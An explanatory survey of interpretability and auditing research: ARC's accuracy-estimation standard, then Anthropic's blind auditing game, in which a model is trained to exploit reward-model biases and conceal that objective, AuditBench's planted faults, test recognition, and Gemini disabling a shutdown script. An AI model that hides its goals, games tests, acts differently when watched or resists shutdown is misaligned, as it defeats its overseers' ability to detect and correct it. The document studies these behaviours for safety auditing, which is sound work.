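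The conjecture rests on the idea that large discrepancies have causes. If a simple analysis gives an average of 0.50, the true average is 0.49, and the gap is too large to be chance, then something in the network's structure must produce it, and an explanation could point that out. If the gap does come from chance, for instance because the output depends on only 1,024 effectively random cases, the method can check as many of those cases as time allows. The argument is plausible, but ARC does not claim to have proved the conjecture. Even if it is true, a good explanation may exist that nobody can find. ARC also proposes a stronger version, in which a second program builds the explanation while the network trains and takes no longer than training does.

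### Counting bits of surprise

ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether an explanation is complete. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads carries one bit. If nobody could explain why the 10-parameter network works, 1,000 right answers in a row would be as surprising as 1,000 heads, or 1,000 bits. A good explanation replaces this with a few facts about the weights, which carry far fewer bits. ARC adds up the facts it had to check:

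| Fact about the 10-parameter network | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₁ and a₂ is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| a₁ and a₂ agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Rescaling the weights and deducing the shape of the wedges add nothing to the total, because the rescaling works for any weights and the shape follows from facts already in the table. The resulting estimate is almost exact, so almost no surprise remains about the accuracy itself.

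By this measure, an understanding is full if the total is no larger than the amount of optimisation used to select the network. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks is 10 bits of optimisation. ARC finds it plausible that training applied about 40 bits here, because it probably had to make a₁ and a₂ nearly equal.

That is a judgement, because ARC did not measure the amount of optimisation. The count also depends on what the analyst would have expected beforehand. Agreement to 1 part in 2,048 carries 11 bits only if all degrees of disagreement were about equally likely.

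The measure rules out explanations that merely list cases. A network's optimisation can't exceed the number of bits needed to store its weights, which is 320 for ten 32-bit numbers. For much deeper networks, checking every region would take far more bits than that limit. ARC therefore accepts the region-by-region account of the smallest network as full understanding but would not accept one for a much deeper network.

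### Whether the standard is fair

The rules for the five units in the 432-parameter network are short, and anyone can use them with a pencil to predict roughly what those units will do on a new list. Many people would say that ARC therefore understands part of the network. ARC agrees, but rightly calls the explanation incomplete because it does not lead to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. The five rules are compatible with an accuracy of 60% or 99%, since the network's answer also depends on the other 11 units. The rules also do not show which lists the network gets wrong.

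A numerical standard also helps catch explanations that are convincing but wrong. A wrong explanation may fit a network fairly well, as the clock formula did for a pizza network, but it is much less likely to predict the accuracy of many noisy copies of the network to within a fraction of a percentage point.

But sampling is especially hard to beat on small networks, because running them takes so little computation. A computer can do 29 million multiplications in a fraction of a second. An analyst would fail even after correctly explaining every unit if turning the explanation into an equally accurate estimate took ten times as much arithmetic as sampling. Anyone who only wanted to know the accuracy would run the network. ARC cares about the comparison because it hopes to estimate things that sampling cannot, above all the probability of rare and catastrophic behaviour. Efficiency matters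 for that purpose, but it is a poor measure of how much a person has understood.

An analysis could also meet the standard without helping anyone understand the network. ARC expects explanations of large networks to be in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A program would use them to produce the estimate. *AlgZoo* therefore describes ARC's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". A summary of a talk from October 2025, *Low probability estimation*, however, suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

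An explanation that only a program can read could warn people of a danger, but it does not make a network interpretable to them, however accurate the estimate. The standard is a fair test of whether an explanation accounts for a network's accuracy, but it is too strict for judging whether someone has learned something useful.

### Readers who took up the challenge

At least two readers tried to explain the 432-parameter network after ARC published it. One modelled units 1, 6, 7 and 8 with linear formulas based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far. The coefficients in these formulas depended on how long ago the largest number had appeared. The formulas fitted the units' activity well, including that of unit 8, which is not among ARC's five. The reader acknowledged that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standard.

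A reader who posts as martin keane made a longer attempt. Switching off almost any unit greatly reduced accuracy, so the network needs nearly all of them. But when keane replaced every number in each list except the two largest with zero, the network got every list right, so its mistakes on ordinary lists seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers.

keane found that the network's final state lies on a spiral, and that the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position in the list. The network also has to avoid confusing the largest number with the second-largest. A smaller shift in the state, about a quarter of the size, does this by lowering the logit for the position of the largest number and raising the logit for the second-largest.

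Another commenter asked whether keane could turn the account into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing these patterns from the weights instead of observing them while the network runs. keane then worked out which ReLUs are on at each step after the network has read a large number. Once that pattern is known, the remaining steps are linear and can be multiplied into a single matrix. There is a different matrix for each possible pair of positions of the two largest numbers.

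This is real progress, because it derives much of the network's behaviour from its weights. But keane's formula for the final state uses only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no mistakes on lists that those two numbers fully describe. The formula therefore cannot account for the 4.7% of ordinary lists that the network gets wrong, which an estimate of accuracy has to predict. keane was unsure whether the work met ARC's brief.

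### Estimates for wide, untrained networks

ARC regards the analysis of individual units as a warm-up and wants a general algorithm that produces estimates automatically. In May 2026 it announced one that beats sampling, though for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate the average output of ordinary layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, without running the networks.

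The average output of a ReLU in the first layer is easy to calculate. A weighted sum of independent normal inputs is itself normal, and if it has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the ReLU's average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. For example, if the inputs have variance 1, a unit with weights of 3 and 4 has σ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so its average output is about 2.

After the first ReLUs, the values are no longer normal, and units that share inputs are correlated. The algorithm therefore describes the whole layer with cumulants and passes them to the next layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. In a wide random network these departures are small, because each unit's input is a sum of many terms. If the algorithm keeps cumulants up to order K in a network with n units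 per layer, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

For networks of a fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their best version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error, once n is large enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

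These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling does, because nobody has seriously tried to make them fast on real hardware.

The advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the average output became the probability that a value exceeds a threshold. With about as much computing as 5,695 random runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. A tester who saw no such event in 5,695 runs could conclude only that its probability was probably below 0.05%. Ordinary testing handles rare faults worst, so the result would be very valuable if it carried over to trained networks.

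So far the algorithm does not work on these networks. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm drops those. ARC hopes to record which ones matter as training proceeds and pass that information to the algorithm, but calls this step much harder. The networks that look for the second-largest number are also recurrent, and ARC expects recurrent networks to be much more difficult even with random weights, because using the same weights at every step lets complicated structure build up. The 432-parameter network also differs from the solved case in being only 16 units wide.

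Depth causes problems even for random networks. In June 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms, which it conceded break down as networks get deeper. The first main phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers widened the networks to 1,024 units and reduced them to 16 layers to give cumulant methods a better chance.

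*A technique census of Phase 1*, which one participant compiled with help from a language model, covers the methods that other contestants had published. According to the census, the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold with 4 layers to 1.3-fold with 32, and a second-order method had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Analytic estimates still helped when combined with sampling. One team estimated the average activity at the sixth layer analytically, used it to cancel part of the random variation in its samples, and reduced the error by a factor of 2.4. The census may have missed better methods, because the contestants at the top of the public ranking had not published theirs.

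In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the group's executive director says the programme depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network that produces the regularity, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

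## A language model with a planted hidden objective, audited blind

Unlike ARC's researchers, who knew what their small networks were supposed to do, someone who audits a chatbot before release may not know what kind of fault to look for, or whether there is one. In 2025, to test whether an audit can succeed under these conditions, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of people to work out what the objective was. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes this auditing game. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of automated audits.

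### Planting the objective

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a model organism. This one's objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. For example, it might add chocolate to a recipe that doesn't need it, or end an explanation of photosynthesis by recommending documentaries.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. They trained their version in three stages, like the original.

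In the first stage, the model read synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer replies that state a country's population in brackets, give numbers with needless decimal places, or encourage people to vote.

The second stage trained the model to act on what it had read. Anthropic had used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for this, but the replication used a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred reply was the one that exploited more biases.

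The researchers left five of the biases out of this stage, so the model had read about them but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. It still learned to exploit them, which suggests that it had picked up the general aim of pleasing reward models, not just separate habits. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring replies was worse at exploiting these five.

The third stage trained the model to conceal its objective. One of the supposed biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to replies that admit to flaws caused by training. Claude wrote conversations meant to make the model confess, and the researchers trained the model to prefer replies that revealed nothing. Before this stage, automated questioning often got the model to talk about the biases. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the secret or could write the opening words of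 the model's reply.

### Questioning the model indirectly

The concealment training covered what the model says as an assistant. To get around it, Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. They also had it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits, which stopped mid-sentence just before giving the cause of those habits.

The first method revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples, and the second in 11.4%. Such low rates can be enough, because an auditor can take as many samples as they like. At 11.4%, twenty independent samples have a 91% chance of including at least one revealing text. At 1.2%, a 95% chance takes about 250 samples. The auditor would still have to recognise the revealing texts among the others.

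Neither method worked on the replication after the third stage. The two models had the same objective and had been trained on the same documents, but they started from different base models and differed somewhat in their later training. A method that overcomes concealment in one model may therefore fail on another with the same fault.

### Splitting internal activity into features

When questioning fails, an auditor with access to the weights can look at the model's internal activity. At each token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, because a concept is usually spread over many numbers and each number helps represent many concepts.

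A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate the concepts. It turns the list into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original list from those features:

features = ReLU(E × activity + b)

rebuilt activity = D × features + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. In a common version, training minimises

loss = (size of the rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of all the features)

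The second term penalises active features, and λ sets how strongly. Suppose the activity is the pair (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, which stand for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the pair exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, so the feature values sum to 7. It can also rebuild the pair as 5 times the third direction, for a sum of 5. The penalty is lower for the second description, which uses one active feature instead of two.

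The autoencoder's features come without labels, so a person or a language model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and writes a label for it. The label is a guess about what the passages have in common.

### One feature behind many habits

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used an autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model, before anyone planted the objective. They ran the faulty model on all the prompts from the second stage of training. They added up each feature's activity at the token that marks the assistant's turn, then examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

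One of these features, number 30277, was active where the model was exploiting a bias, such as when it quoted a population, added a needless decimal place, recommended a film or told someone to vote. These habits have no obvious connection, so a shared feature suggests that they have a common source. The feature was also active on the documents from the first stage, both where they described the biases and where they mentioned the Oxford study that had supposedly discovered them.

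In the ordinary Llama model, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology, and sometimes to text about machine learning. Training had apparently attached the new objective to an existing feature. An auditor who relied on a label written for the ordinary model would probably have read "technical and scientific terms" and not investigated the feature further.

The researchers knew the objective when they looked through the 20 features, and their prompts came from the faulty model's own training data. They say they don't know whether the discovery would have helped a team working blind. The feature's pattern of activity also doesn't prove that it causes the habits. Switching the feature off and seeing whether the habits stop would be a better test.

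The autoencoder in the original game had an advantage over this one because Anthropic had trained it on the synthetic documents. Its success was therefore partly due to access to the training data.

### Replaying the game with automated auditors

Four teams are too few to show how well people do at this kind of audit. If each team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would be compatible with any chance between about 19% and 99%. A team that has learned the answer also can't repeat the audit with different tools.

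Language models can repeat a blind audit, since each run starts without knowledge of the last. In July 2025 Anthropic reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an agent based on a language model found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early idea and stop considering others. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

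Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. Semantic search finds passages in the training data by meaning instead of exact wording. So internal analysis added something beyond questioning the model and reading its data, at least for this agent and this fault. But Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on other models.

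The data search also had an unusually easy target, because someone had written thousands of words explaining the objective and put them in the training data. OpenAI found no such document when it traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, so it had to compare the scores of replies with and without creature words.

### Fifty-six faulty models and thirteen sets of tools

A tool that helps with one planted fault may be useless for another. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore planted 14 different faults, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each fault in two ways, with documents describing it or with conversations demonstrating it. They also used two kinds of concealment training. The milder kind trains the model on replies that don't reveal the fault, and the stronger kind also penalises confessions. The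 combinations give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if a language model judged that at least one of them described the fault. There were 16 runs for each combination of target and tools. The table gives the reported overall success rates for some of the tools.

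| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The target continues plain text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target continues a reply that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | The auditor has to write every prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
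| Petri summaries | The auditor reads about 50 ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A pattern linked to honest replies is added to the target's internal activity | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts. It accounts for nearly all the improvement in the three best results, since the same methods without it did no better than ordinary chat. Agents that had text completion but no helper did not use text completion at all in two thirds of their runs.

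Tools that work on the model's internals helped with some targets. For models that had learned the fault from documents and received the milder concealment training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by about 4 points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

Internal analysis did help in one case, a model that argued against regulating AI whenever a conversation turned to particular laws. The auditor identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had shown features about AI governance and criticism of government, so the auditor asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time, although the researchers picked out this case as a striking one. Text completion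 and prefilling with a helper did better than the autoencoder on the same model, each succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

In another case, the autoencoder provided good evidence, but the auditor failed to use it. The target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. Features for the input and output formats of programming competitions were active, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable auditor might have used this evidence, so the results reflect Haiku 4.5's ability as much as the autoencoder's usefulness.

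Honesty steering made the audits worse because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. The Petri summaries also drew the auditor's attention away from other possibilities. With the summaries, the auditor spotted a model that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but it spotted one that withheld information to protect animals in 37 runs, compared with 60.

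How the researchers trained the target mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind of target and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

These audits were also easier than a real one would be in that the auditor knew there was a fault, had ten guesses, and never had to declare a model sound. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller blind test that included sound models. In that test, a person working with an automated agent classified all five models correctly, while the agent alone found only one of the three saboteurs.

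### What a planted fault leaves out

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what it is, so they can count how often an audit misses it. This is a great advantage over studying natural faults, because no one knows how many faults audits of ChatGPT or Claude have missed.

But the result also depends on how the researchers planted the fault. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models trained in different ways to have the same fault. In most cases, the easiest variant to interpret was substantially easier than the hardest. No training method consistently produced models that were easier to interpret across faults, interpretability tools and types of model, although the paper's own "integrated" method often produced harder ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tries to make planted faults more realistic, using models trained on medical questions. Its measures of realism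 correlate with how the models fare in audits, but the paper says it hasn't shown that one causes the other.

The best evidence on naturally occurring faults comes from *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude pick out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see which changes stopped the behaviour.

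In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies. The input names caused most of these errors, since only 1 reply in 30 was wrong after the agent renamed the inputs a and b.

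Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools: a sparse autoencoder; an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about internal activity; and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes that activity in words. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour, both with and without each tool. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 or less.

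None of the tools improved the predictions for either model. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after another model had adjusted each tool's prompts and settings overnight.

All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, and Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing reason for the difference. A planted fault often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, an auditor can list the concepts active inside it and look for one that the prompt never mentions. Gemma's mistake produced no such concept. The names "max" and "min" were in the prompt and the range was in the reply, so an accurate description of the model's activity would include both, and neither would look out of place. To explain the mistake, the description would also have to identify the names as its cause. The natural-language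 autoencoder's descriptions included such a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The test covers only faults whose cause somebody can confirm by editing a prompt, and an auditor doesn't need internal tools for those. The tools were also limited to reading the model's activity, because changing it would have come close to running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues treat their result as a warning about harder questions where nobody can check the tool's output, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test.

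The researchers also asked models to predict which edits would change their own behaviour. Models became much better at this after training on the results of such experiments, but a different model trained on the same results predicted just as well. There was therefore no sign that a model has information about itself that an outsider can't learn.

High success rates on planted faults are therefore weak evidence that an audit would find natural ones. Failures are harder to interpret, because researchers train the model to hide the planted fault, which can make it more difficult to find than a natural one such as ChatGPT's goblins.

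### Accounts of single behaviours in large models

Mechanistic work on large models has mostly explained one behaviour at a time. Anthropic's circuit tracing maps how features influence one another while a model answers a prompt. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher who favours full reverse engineering, says this method gives up some rigour to work on the largest models.

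Natural-language autoencoders have produced accounts that are easier to summarise. In one, a model was completing a rhyming couplet. By the end of the first line, its internal activity already represented a candidate for the last word of the second, and the model then wrote towards that word. In another, a model worked out the correct answer to a calculation while reading the problem, and used that answer instead of a calculator's wrong result.

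Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published accounts of this kind and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause each time from a description of the behaviour alone. These four cases therefore don't support the usual defence of such tools, which is that they suggest ideas nobody would otherwise have had. The accounts may still be right, and a guess needs evidence before anyone should act on it.

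### Full understanding or useful tools

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had worked out how a small network does modular addition. He had already told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

The team's essay, *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, argues that researchers easily fool themselves about how much they understand. It therefore recommends choosing a task with a measurable result, trying the simplest methods first, and analysing the model's internals only if those fail. It names the auditing game as a good task for this.

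The team draws the lesson from its own work in 2024, when it spent much of its time improving sparse autoencoders. It judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity with few features, but nobody could say how useful a given improvement was. When the team finally tried practical tasks, the results were often poor. For instance, it had expected classifiers built on a few features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team still considers autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody was looking for, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field had put into them.

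The main example of success in Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of existing tests because it recognised them as tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda stresses that this simple method worked better than complex ones.

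That is a useful contribution to an audit, and it didn't require reverse-engineering Claude. The 8% figure needs some care, though, because steering can create bad behaviour as well as uncover it. Honesty steering made the AuditBench models produce confessions to faults they didn't have. Subtracting other directions of the same size would show how much of the 8% comes from simply disturbing the model.

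In another of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, without analysing its internals, and traced the behaviour to confusion between that instruction and another to finish a set of mathematics problems. When the prompt gave the shutdown priority, the model always complied.

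*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replies that methods like these may stop working without warning. It compares them to fixing a program by changing settings until the fault goes away. Someone who knows why a fix works can better predict when it will fail. Full understanding should also help most where behaviour doesn't provide enough evidence, as with a model that behaves well only to avoid detection. One commenter added that if developers train a model against a warning signal, it may learn to hide whatever the signal detects.

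The essay also describes progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the explanation left out other parts of the network. A newer method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. But the method requires training new models to be simple inside. The author thinks it could be extended to existing models, which would matter much more for an audit. The author also concedes that every existing interpretability method scores zero under the strictest available measures.

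A sceptical commenter asked what full understanding would mean. A large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and an answer about one part can be trusted only if no other part interferes. Other parts often do interfere, because they can compensate when a researcher removes one. If the goal is only to answer particular questions more reliably, the commenter saw little difference between that and the pragmatic programme.

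Another reader objected to the pragmatic programme from the opposite side, arguing that major scientific discoveries seldom begin with a plan for how they will be useful, and that a field that demands such plans will miss those discoveries. The DeepMind team accepts that this may be true and wants some researchers to continue with basic science, but thinks too many already prefer it.

The evidence since then favours the pragmatic side on what works now. In AuditBench, well-organised questioning beat every internal tool. ARC's failure to explain a network with 432 parameters, published the month before, suggests that full understanding of a chatbot is a very long way off. Karvonen's results are harder to assign to either side. The three tools that failed are the kind a pragmatic auditor would use. They may have failed because a model's activity doesn't contain the causes of its behaviour,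 in which case an auditor has to study the weights or circuits, or because the tools need better training. Giving Claude Opus a circuit-level analysis of Gemma and repeating the predictions would help to distinguish these two explanations.
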